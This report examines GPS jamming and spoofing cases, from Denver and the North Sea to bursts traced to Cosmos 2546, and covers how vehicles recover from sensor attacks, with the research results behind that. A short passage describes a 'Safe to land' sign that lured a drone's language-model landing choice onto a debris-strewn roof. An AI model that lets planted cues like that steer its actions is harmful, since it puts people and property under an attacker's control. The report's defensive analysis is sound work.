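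Aircraft can miss interference near the ground. *Kaliningrad Jamming and Spoofing Up Close* (Inside GNSS, 2025) describes a detector that the company GPSPatron and Gdynia Maritime University put on a building facing the Gulf of Gdańsk in Poland. In nine months it recorded more than 84 hours of interference, mostly jamming, and none of it correlated with the events that aircraft detected. A weak jammer near the ground can disrupt a harbour without affecting the airliners overhead. Maps that combine a whole day's reports, on the other hand, can overstate interference. Inside GNSS notes that a short, intense event can mark an area red even though GPS worked there for most of the day.

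Ships' AIS broadcasts have similar limits. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a tool for finding signs of spoofing in these broadcasts, warns that AIS data alone cannot establish who was responsible.

### Denver: a transmitter found after 33 hours

In January 2022 pilots near Denver International Airport began to report losing GPS. The interference also affected rail traffic and communications towers, but nobody was hurt. The interference lasted 33 hours, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) located the transmitter and had it shut down, according to CISA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022), a short report from the US cybersecurity agency.

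The interference was never much in doubt, because receivers of many kinds failed at once. On the ground it reached about 50 nautical miles from the transmitter. Aircraft at up to 36,000 feet lost GPS as far as 230 nautical miles away, almost exactly the horizon distance for that height, so the Earth's curvature may have limited the range, rather than the transmitter's power.

Investigators could have started sooner. An aircraft first broadcast a NIC of 0 at 20:58 UTC, but the first pilot reports came at 22:25. When Liu and colleagues ran their detection software on the recorded broadcasts, its estimate of the chance that someone or something was jamming the area rose from an initial 10% to 95% at 21:14. In *DHS CISA GPS Programs*, Roskind told a meeting of civil GPS users that the government had no automated system for monitoring interference across the country and relied entirely on reports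 from others.

The Denver case also provided a rare test of the location method, because the Department of Transportation gave the Stanford researchers the transmitter's exact position. Their estimate was within 0.1 degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 11 kilometres from north to south. A search team could use an estimate that accurate to find the general area, but not to identify a building.

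CISA concluded that the transmission was unintentional, but its report does not name the transmitter's owner or explain how the mistake happened. Roskind called the transmission an "interfering DoD signal", which points to the Department of Defense. GPS World's *What happened to GPS in Denver* reported that officials had not answered earlier requests for information. Outsiders cannot check CISA's finding, but an accident is still the most plausible explanation, since it is hard to see why the American military would deliberately disrupt a major American airport for a day and a half.

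### Dallas: interference that ended by itself

Nine months later, aircraft lost GPS within about 40 nautical miles of Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport. The airport closed a runway and controllers rerouted flights. Government sources reported that the disruption lasted 44 hours. After removing misleading reports, Liu and colleagues found that significant interference lasted about 24 hours, with a five-hour gap in the middle when it affected no aircraft.

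The affected area was shaped like a cone instead of a circle. The transmitter may have had a directional antenna, or obstacles may have blocked its signal to the east and west. In the last hours the affected area moved southeast, probably because the transmitter's power, direction or position had changed. The team left out those hours and assumed a fixed directional antenna. Its best estimate of the transmitter's location was near Waco, southwest of the airport.

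Nobody has been able to check that estimate. The interference ended by itself and investigators never found the source, according to *DHS Report on Denver Jamming* by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for better protection of satellite navigation. Investigators therefore had no equipment to examine and no owner to question. The five-hour gap could mean that someone switched a jammer off for the night, but a faulty transmitter can also work intermittently.

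An earlier case came closer to disaster. In 2019, a passenger aircraft was approaching Sun Valley, Idaho, through smoke and haze when interference drew it off course towards a mountain. A radar controller hundreds of miles away noticed and intervened. GPS World reports that the source of the interference was never identified either.

### A working week without a jammer

While studying the Dallas event, Zixi Liu also traced the Texas and Oklahoma reports to military aerobatics. The reports had stopped at weekends, on public holidays and between Christmas and New Year, and a former official told GPS World that this pattern was typical of a large organisation. The military announces its jamming tests at White Sands in New Mexico, but nobody had announced any for these areas, so some experts suspected accidental interference.

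The former official was right about the organisation, but there was probably no interference. The schedule showed that people were involved, but not that they were transmitting anything. Investigators settled the case through the comparison with neighbouring aircraft, which they could have made on the first day.

### Phantom aircraft over Washington

On 1 March 2025 several crews landing at Washington's Reagan airport received urgent warnings about aircraft that did not exist. The warnings came from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which finds nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

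The system issued ten instructions to climb or descend during the first week of March, and three aircraft broke off their landings, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the counter-drone system for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep the signal out of neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms without giving notice.

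Senator Ted Cruz gave a slightly different account, saying that the Secret Service and the Navy were testing counter-drone equipment in the band that TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed this at a Senate hearing. But Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied carrying out any such test on 1 March. The denial does not necessarily contradict the FAA's finding, because the Secret Service could have switched the system on for another reason. The two representatives asked whether the system had been used for a test or in response to a possible drone.

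Either way, someone transmitted on purpose, and the crews seem to have been accidental victims. Cruz said that the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently". The false readings were specific enough to make aircraft take evasive action, so a detailed and convincing false reading does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

### Von der Leyen's flight to Plovdiv

On 31 August 2025 a chartered aircraft carrying European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had trouble with its GPS on the way from Warsaw to Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The next day the *Financial Times* reported that the plane had circled for an hour and landed using paper maps after suspected Russian interference. The Commission said the Bulgarian authorities suspected "blatant interference from Russia".

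Evidence soon contradicted much of this account, as Nilsson-Julien and Jones (2025) report in *Conflicting reports emerge on suspected Russian GPS jamming*. The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 found that the flight had taken about 1 hour 57 minutes, only nine minutes longer than expected. It had left Warsaw an hour late, which may explain the reported hour. Bulgarian authorities said the crew had landed using the instrument landing system, whose radio beams come from the ground.

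Nilsson-Julien and Jones (2025) report in *Bulgaria U-turns on claim Moscow jammed GPS of von der Leyen's plane* that the aircraft's transponder also sent a NIC of 8 throughout the flight. This is strong evidence against wide-area jamming like that reported by aircraft near the Baltic. But the pilot tells controllers about "issues with the GPS" in a recording, so something did go wrong. Ian Petchenik of Flightradar24 suggested that the fault could have been inside the aircraft, since its avionics can have trouble using a good signal.

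Mahmoud Elsanhoury, a telecommunications engineer at the University of Vaasa in Finland, concluded the opposite, arguing that a good signal combined with a pilot flying in circles was a strong sign of spoofing. He is right that a high NIC cannot rule out spoofing, since the navigation system on the Dan Air flight to Bacău indicated high accuracy while the aircraft was miles off course. But the circling is weak evidence, because crews often circle while they prepare for a different kind of approach. A spoofed aircraft would also be expected to broadcast a false track, but this one's track showed it circling over the airport where it then landed. The transponder could conceivably have been using a different receiver from the one the pilots had trouble with, though.

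Bulgaria's position changed several times. On 4 September the deputy prime minister, Grozdan Karadjov, denied that the government had sent the Commission any information on the matter. Bulgaria had given EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a report of the pilot's conversation with the tower, which mentioned "minor issues" but not Russia. The prime minister, Rosen Zhelyazkov, told parliament there was no evidence of prolonged jamming. Later that day he said equipment on the aircraft might have detected jamming that ground instruments missed. He then ordered an investigation, although the authorities had at first said there would not be one.

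The best evidence was probably in the aircraft. Karadjov said EASA still had to remove the onboard computers and see what they had recorded. Those records could show whether the receivers lost their signals, computed a wrong position or worked normally while another component failed.

The accusation against Russia came before anyone had shown that there was interference. Russian jamming is common near the EU's eastern border, so Russia is a reasonable suspect once jamming is established. But that pattern is much weaker evidence of whether a particular aircraft was jammed over southern Bulgaria.

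### Twenty minutes over the North Sea

The jamming of 9 November 2026 left much clearer traces. From 17:08 to 17:27 UTC, aircraft hundreds of kilometres apart lost GPS accuracy almost simultaneously. Analysts took this as a sign of jamming, not spoofing, according to Novosti's *ALARM IZNAD SEVERNOG MORA* (2026). Dagens PS's *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* reports that the affected area was about 510 kilometres across. One strong transmitter near sea level could cover that area, since the horizon for an airliner at cruising height is about 430 kilometres away in every direction.

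The published counts differ largely because they measure different things:

| What was counted | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Pilot reports to Nats, the British air traffic control provider | 0 |
| Flights that lost GPS while approaching Amsterdam | 7 |
| First analysis of aircraft broadcasts | About 80 |
| Later analysis, largest number at one moment | 92 |
| Later analysis, total | About 140 |

Both analyses came from John Wiseman, who created GPSJam.org. The first placed the transmitter 80 to 110 nautical miles north of the Dutch island of Texel. The second, by his company Hexbird, placed it about 190 miles off the English coast, in roughly the same part of the sea. UA.News reports that the estimated height was consistent with a transmitter on a ship, but Wiseman could not establish its exact position.

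Three Russian cargo ships, the *Lady R*, the *Lady D* and the *Maia-1*, were sailing south through the area with a naval escort, apparently the corvette *Stoikiy*. Four days after the jamming, an open-source ship tracker wrote that Russian units were "almost certainly" responsible, according to Freedom Bunker's *'First Time This Far West'* (2026).

Reports disagree about how close the ships were to the source. Dagens PS places them exactly there, while Novosti reports that they were outside the zone Hexbird's main model calculated as most likely. Both could be loosely true, because Wiseman's first estimate alone covered a range of 30 nautical miles. A satellite radar image taken during the incident also shows an unidentified object near vessels believed to belong to the convoy. It may have been the escort, but its position in an image cannot show whether it was transmitting.

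The case against the warship is therefore circumstantial. James Droxford, a former naval intelligence officer, argued that the jamming's location and short duration suggested an attempt to deter Western surveillance of the convoy. Ramsey Faragher thought that jamming over such a large area probably came from a dedicated military platform, according to London Loves Business' *Russian warship suspected of jamming 140 planes off UK coast*. A year earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had also reported GPS jamming while a British frigate was following the Russian ship *Yantar*.

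These arguments make the escort the leading suspect, but each has a gap. French and Dutch naval vessels were reportedly shadowing the convoy, so the escort may not have been the only military ship nearby. LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* also points out that it is unclear whether there were any surveillance aircraft in the area to deter. Hexbird said that its analysis could neither identify the convoy as the source nor rule it out. The Dutch authority for digital infrastructure, RDI, has opened an investigation.

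A jammer this powerful was probably switched on deliberately, and the Dutch air traffic control service thinks so too. But if Droxford is right about the purpose, the airliners were affected unintentionally, much as they were in Washington.

### Brief bursts from space

Since 2019, something has been disrupting satellite navigation across Europe, Greenland and Canada for a few seconds at a time. *Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) traced the disruption to Russian early-warning satellites, which watch for missile launches. The evidence for the source is the strongest in any of these cases, but the purpose is unknown.

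They began with 165 reference stations, fixed receivers that record the signal-to-noise ratio of each navigation satellite once a second. To find short drops, they compared each reading with those a few seconds either side:

drop = (reading before + reading after) / 2 − reading now

If a station records 45 decibels before and after and 39 in between, the drop is 6 decibels. The team averaged the drop over all the satellites a station was tracking. They set the alarm so that noise would trigger it once in 10,000 readings, which means eight or nine false alarms per station every day. An alarm at one station therefore meant little, but on 9 June 2021 the alarm was triggered at 58 stations at the same time.

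The team found 75 days between January 2019 and early May 2026 on which such an event cut the ratio by at least 5 decibels, or to less than a third of its usual value, at one or more stations. Seventeen of those days were in 2020 and 12 were in 2025. Weaker events occurred on another 47 days.

A natural cause was unlikely because these events lasted less than ten seconds, affected only a narrow range of frequencies and were strongest around the Baltic. A solar radio burst can weaken reception across the whole sunlit side of the Earth, and one in November 2025 lasted hundreds of seconds and affected several navigation frequencies. The events also happened mostly on weekdays and during working hours, which solar activity would not explain.

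No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached all the affected stations at once. For the June 2021 event, the source had to be at least 1,212 kilometres up to be above the horizon at every station. That left 201 known satellites as candidates.

### Locating a satellite by arrival times

To narrow the list, the researchers needed recordings of the interference itself. On 11 February 2026 receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim captured the same burst for 2.3 seconds. By sliding one recording along the other until they matched, the team could measure how much later the signal reached one city than the other. Radio waves travel at a known speed, c, so

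distance to Trondheim − distance to Amsterdam = c × (arrival time in Trondheim − arrival time in Amsterdam)

If the signal reached Trondheim one millisecond later, for example, the source would be 300 kilometres farther from Trondheim than from Amsterdam. The points in space that satisfy that condition form a curved surface, so a single measurement cannot pinpoint the source.

A satellite moves, however, so the difference changes over time. The team measured it 40 times over two seconds and compared the results with the values predicted for each catalogued satellite. Among the satellites above the horizon at every affected station, only Cosmos 2546 matched. Once the team allowed for a constant error of 188 metres, well within the uncertainty of the satellite's published orbit, the measurements typically differed from the prediction by 1.2 metres. One Starlink satellite also matched the timing,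 but it was over the Pacific Ocean, and its signal could not have reached Europe from there.

The team assumed that published orbits could be wrong by about 10 kilometres in each direction. They could raise that figure to 500 kilometres before any other satellite became a plausible match.

The arrival times identify Cosmos 2546 as the source of one burst, at a frequency close to one used by the Chinese BeiDou system. The interference in the main GPS band came just before this burst and had a similar pattern, so it almost certainly came from the same satellite. The link to the earlier events is less direct. Cosmos 2546 was launched in May 2020, after the first of them, and was not over Europe during some later ones. But on all 75 days, at least one satellite of its six-member constellation was high in the sky for every affected station. This is weaker evidence than the arrival times, because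 a constellation built to watch the northern hemisphere will often have a satellite in such a position.

### Test, message or mistake?

Clements and colleagues leave the question of intent open, writing that the interference would be a serious escalation "if deliberate". A person familiar with a briefing of senior US Air Force officials told the *New York Times* that the Russian satellites were responsible but did not specify the intent, according to Sky News' *Russian satellites have been causing GPS disruption across Europe, scientists claim* (2026).

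The working hours point to human activity, as they did in Texas, but don't show what kind. People testing a weapon work those hours, and so do people who send commands to satellites or download their data. Large bursts on the same day often came at multiples of 150 seconds, which suggests a programmed sequence. On several days a weak burst came a few minutes before a strong one. An engineer might test a jammer that way, or might start any powerful transmitter at low power first.

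The frequencies are also ambiguous. On 15 of the 75 days, a burst near the GPS frequency gave way to one near the BeiDou frequency, and the two never seemed to be active together. A weapon designed to deny navigation might well switch between systems like this. But neither signal was centred on the frequency it disrupted. The one near GPS was about 2 megahertz above it, and the one near BeiDou was more than 2 megahertz below. A jammer could still work with this offset, because the signal near GPS was about 5 megahertz wide, but the offset could also mean that the transmission had some other purpose and happened to spill into the navigation bands.

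An attack that weakened reception for only a few seconds would also achieve little. Before the team had identified the satellite, Todd Humphreys, one of the paper's three authors, said of the bursts that "if this is deliberate, it's a strange kind of deliberate". UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Investigating Europe's Space-Borne GNSS Interference* raised the possibility that routine satellite maintenance caused the bursts without the operator knowing. Two American GPS satellites and one BeiDou satellite have interfered with navigation by mistake before, leaking stray tones apparently because of faulty or badly configured hardware. But those tones were continuous and much weaker than the bursts, so they are not a close match. The bursts also recurred for seven years, which makes it harder to believe that the operator did not know about them, and an operator that has read the paper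 can no longer be unaware.

### Why finding the source did not settle intent

| Case | Was there interference? | Where did it come from? | Was it meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Yes; many receivers failed together | A transmitter the FCC found | Officially no; the reasons are unpublished |
| Dallas | Yes; many aircraft lost GPS | Unknown; perhaps near Waco | Unknown |
| Texas and Oklahoma | Probably not; aircraft nearby were unaffected | Aerobatic manoeuvres | No |
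| Washington | Yes; the FAA analysed the spectrum | A counter-drone system | The transmission was, the false alerts apparently not |
| Plovdiv | Disputed; the pilot's report conflicts with transponder data | Unknown | Unknown |
| North Sea | Yes; aircraft far apart lost GPS together | Probably a ship, not identified | Probably, but the purpose is unknown |
| Satellite bursts | Yes; dozens of stations recorded them together | Cosmos 2546, from arrival times | Unknown |

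Investigators could usually establish whether there was interference by comparing independent receivers. To locate the source, they also needed the interference to last long enough or recur. The Denver transmitter stayed on long enough for the FCC to reach it. *Jammer on the Horizon* notes that short jamming can end before the authorities move their direction-finding equipment into place, and the North Sea event lasted only 20 minutes. The satellite bursts were even shorter, but they recurred for seven years, so researchers could have receivers running before the next one.

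Investigators cannot tell a sender's purpose from the signal alone, so they needed other evidence of intent. In Washington, the FAA could compare what the Secret Service had agreed to transmit with what the system did transmit. In Denver, the government could question the transmitter's operators, who seem to have been its own. For a Russian satellite or warship, the equivalent evidence would be orders, test plans or operating logs, which Western investigators cannot demand.

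## What should be done while the cause is unknown?

Investigators needed 33 hours to find the Denver transmitter and years to trace the satellite bursts, but a drone with a disturbed gyroscope may have only a few seconds to respond. Much of what it can usefully do in that time is the same whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

### Which responses need a cause?

A vehicle can ignore a suspect sensor, slow down, switch to a backup or stop. These responses make sense whether a receiver is broken or someone is spoofing it. Repair, prosecution and retaliation depend on the cause. A new receiver won't stop a spoofer, prosecutors have to show who transmitted and usually what they intended, and a government that retaliates for an accident may start a conflict.

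How sure people need to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the cause is an attack, F the cost of responding to an attack that never happened, and M the cost of failing to respond to a real one. Responding is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless search for a transmitter does 1 unit of harm and leaving a real spoofer on the air does 50. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%. If retaliating by mistake does 50 units of harm and holding back after a real attack does 5, retaliation is worthwhile only if the chance is above 91%. Dropping a sensor requires good evidence that its reading is wrong, but no estimate of the chance of an attack.

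While the cause is unknown, a backup that works on a different principle is safer than a spare GPS receiver, because a spoofer would deceive the spare too.

### Replacing the affected sensor

Many drones respond to trouble with a fixed fail-safe, such as landing or flying home, but the fail-safe can fail along with the sensor. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) warns that GPS interference may disable a drone's return-to-home function, its obstacle avoidance and its geofence, the virtual boundary that keeps it out of forbidden areas. Landing immediately may also let an attacker capture the drone.

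Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, which they presented at a conference in 2024, describe a system called DeLorean that tries to keep the vehicle on its mission:

1. In normal operation, it stores the vehicle's estimated position, speed and orientation in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds. When a detector raises an alarm, DeLorean discards the current block, which may contain false data, and goes back to the previous one.
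2. It checks which quantities have been changing faster than they do in normal operation, and blames the sensors that measure them.
3. Starting from the stored data, it uses a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate replacements for the blamed sensors' readings. It keeps using the other sensors.
4. A recovery controller steers by this combined estimate until the alarm ends.

The team compared DeLorean with a method that replaces every sensor's readings after any alarm. In these simulations, a mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

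| Types of sensor attacked | Success, DeLorean | Success, all sensors replaced | Delay, DeLorean | Delay, all sensors replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 2.4% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 7.8% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

DeLorean's advantage comes from the sensors it keeps using, so that advantage disappears when all five types are under attack. In one test of the other method, a real drone climbed to 18 metres instead of levelling off at 10 because it had no live reading of its height.

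In tests on four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in every mission when up to three types of sensor were under attack, and in 80% to 90% of missions when more than three were. No vehicle crashed. The researchers inserted the false data in software and did not include obstacles in the tests.

DeLorean also reduced needless recoveries. In simulated wind with no attack, it started a recovery on 5% of flights, compared with 15% to 20% for three other diagnosis methods. There were only 20 flights per method, so DeLorean's 5% is one flight.

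### Staying within safe limits

A vehicle can recover from an attack and still end up somewhere dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, show an older recovery method pulling a drone out of a dive and then flying it at 15 metres, although its minimum height was 25. Their own system trains a recovery controller to obey a safety specification, a list of rules such as

at all times: distance to the nearest obstacle > 5 metres

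The controller learns by trial and error in simulation, against an attacker that also learns. The controller's reward depends on the margin by which it meets each rule. When the reward was simply pass or fail, the controller broke about a quarter of the rules even without an attack.

SpecGuard completed 92% of simulated missions under obvious attacks and 90% under stealthy ones. It had no collisions, even in the missions it failed. About 14% of the attacks still made it break a rule, and this rose to 24% for attacks on GPS and the gyroscope together. On real vehicles, again with false data inserted in software, it succeeded in 18 of 20 missions with a drone and all 20 with a ground rover.

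DeLorean scored 100% against single-sensor attacks in its own tests, but completed only about 46% of missions in the SpecGuard tests. Those missions took place among trees and buildings, and vehicles had to finish within 5 metres of the target. Collisions accounted for 81% of DeLorean's failures. Success rates from open, empty airspace are therefore a poor guide to how well a recovery system would work in a city.

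### How long can a prediction replace a sensor?

Predictions get worse with time, and some errors grow very quickly. Suppose a gyroscope has a constant error, ω, of 0.1 degrees a second. The software's estimate of which way is level tilts a little further each second, so it mistakes a growing part of gravity for sideways acceleration. If nothing corrects this, then after t seconds

position error = g × ω × t³ / 6

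where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is in radians per second. The error is about 3 metres after ten seconds and more than 600 metres after a minute.

Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, tested the effect on a simulated cart that balances a pole using a wheel sensor, a camera and an IMU. Some methods that fall back on prediction kept the pole up through a half-second attack but dropped it every time in the longer attacks. One of them failed even though the researchers gave it the exact time the attack ended. Andersson and Dán's method failed much less often because it excluded only the suspect sensor and recalculated the recent past without it.

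When the evidence is unclear, one method has the system make a small movement, chosen so that its effects differ depending on whether the sensor is trustworthy. In one test, this allowed a sensor to be trusted again sooner after an attack on it had ended. The method has not yet been tried on a real vehicle.

Prediction suits brief, local attacks. The DeLorean tests assumed an attacker with a range of 200 metres, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second would cross the affected area in 40 seconds. Prediction would not help much in the Gulf, where interference often lasted for hours, so a vehicle there needs another source of measurements.

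A group of vehicles can share an independent position reference. In simulations for *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), slow spoofing pushed a swarm's reported positions 3.6 metres off in 400 seconds. Some of the drones had such a reference, and the whole swarm kept its error to about half a metre by measuring the drones' positions relative to one another.

A drone that has to land also needs a safe place to land. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model choose the place from the camera image, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one, but they had not yet evaluated the idea. In simulated flights run by some of the same researchers, a "Safe to land" sign drew a drone onto a roof full of debris, so an attacker might be able to choose the landing place too.

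### Stopping, and being made to stop

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop without falling, so its usual last resort is a controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) simulates cars that receive traffic-light data by radio while an attacker floods the channel. A car treats the data as out of date after half a second, takes another second to change over, and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, it would travel 22.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking. The car could instead continue using its own sensors, but in this simulation they cannot detect a red light.

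Stopping can also be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists a report of a driverless car that stopped in the road near a shooting and obstructed an ambulance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping alone does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because the vehicle has to take its surroundings into account.

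Stopping the car whenever its sensor data looks wrong gives an attacker an easier goal. Steering a car into a ditch requires precise control of its sensor data, while stopping it may take only a brief false obstacle or a disagreement between sensors. A stricter anomaly detector can be set off in more ways. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a test in which mirrors created false lidar objects in front of a real self-driving vehicle, causing it to make emergency stops, including one in the middle of a turn.

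Responding in stages gives an attacker less to gain. The car could slow down first, continue on its remaining sensors if they give a clear enough view, and leave the traffic lane before stopping. The fleet operator can then look for the cause. Several cars stopping at the same spot would suggest that something in the surroundings is responsible, though it might be a reflection rather than an attack.

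### What pilots do

The FAA published a guide to satellite navigation interference in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Beauchamp explains in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* that the guide is advice, not regulation. Its definitions of jamming and spoofing, as quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), describe what the signals do without mentioning intent, so a crew can follow the guide without knowing whether anyone meant harm.

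Crews should report suspected interference to air traffic control immediately and file a written report after landing, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. Controllers can then leave more space around the aircraft. Crews fall back on inertial navigation and, if the airport has them, ground-based aids. Hunt reports that Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

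False terrain warnings are harder to deal with. A commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to switch the warnings off. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, said the false warnings were becoming "normalized". The FAA guide cautions that lost trust in a system can be hard to regain.

Crews should generally obey a terrain warning, because ignoring a real one is far worse than climbing needlessly. If it is 10,000 times worse, a crew should climb even if only one warning in 1,000 is real. Pilots who have heard dozens of false warnings will find that hard to do, but the one on the approach to Bacău was probably genuine. Silencing a warning is reasonable only when the crew has independent evidence of its height and position. Better terrain warning systems would produce fewer false warnings.

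### Navigating without GPS

Each backup has different weaknesses. An airliner's inertial system drifts little enough to guide the aircraft to another airport, but far too much for a landing in fog. A camera can navigate by matching the ground below to stored images or by tracking how the view moves, but it needs light and recognisable features, and Kassas notes that the sea, desert and sky offer few landmarks.

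Ground radio signals are much stronger than satellite signals. Several countries, including the UK, France and South Korea, are building or modernising LORAN, a long-range radio navigation system from the Second World War. Receivers can also use signals not meant for navigation. Kassas reports that his laboratory tracked drones to within a metre using mobile phone masts, and achieved accuracy of a few metres with Starlink communication satellites. His team has also navigated a car by phone signals during live GPS jamming and a ship off Greenland by satellite signals.

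These are a developer's own results, and a receiver that depends on phone masts won't work in mid-ocean. An attacker could jam or imitate some of these signals too. But deceiving GPS, a phone network and a satellite constellation consistently and at the same time would be much harder than deceiving GPS alone.

### When armed forces have to decide

A military commander who misses a real attack can lose a ship, or lose the warning of a strike that the jamming was meant to hide, but treating an accident as an attack can start a fight. In the earlier example of a detector near a war zone, an alarm had a 92% chance of being caused by an attack, just over the 91% threshold for retaliation calculated above. Yet if 100 armed drones each retaliated automatically after one such alarm, about eight would be retaliating when there had been no attack.

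Jamming also makes it more likely that a machine will make the decision. In an interview reported in Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says jamming is one of the main justifications for putting AI in weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link has to navigate, select targets and sometimes attack by itself. The machine would then have the most freedom when its sensor data are least trustworthy and no human can check them.

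In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton argues that if a conventional attack hit satellites or communications systems that also serve a state's nuclear forces, the state could mistake it for preparation for nuclear war. Accidental interference with those systems could presumably cause the same alarm. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worry that a state may be unable to tell whether an autonomous weapon's behaviour was intended. They suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea.

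Commanders can automate immediate protective steps, such as changing the source of navigation or withdrawing a drone, and leave retaliation to people who have time to gather evidence. That evidence must be preserved. When an alarm sounds, DeLorean discards the most recent data because they may be false, but an investigator would want those data. Its stored history takes up only about half a megabyte, so a separate copy would need little storage.

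States can also take that evidence to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and helps states resolve disputes over interference. But, as Mantellassi points out, its rules exclude military uses of radio, so they offer little help with the interference most likely to cause a crisis. International humanitarian law still applies in armed conflict.

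A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more direct model. It set out what their forces should do about harmful interference with each other's command networks. A unit that detected interference could tell nearby forces of the other side that it believed they were the source. If those forces found that they were the source, they had to act quickly to end the interference. Neither side had to prove intent first, but the procedure relied on people being able to reach each other during the interference.
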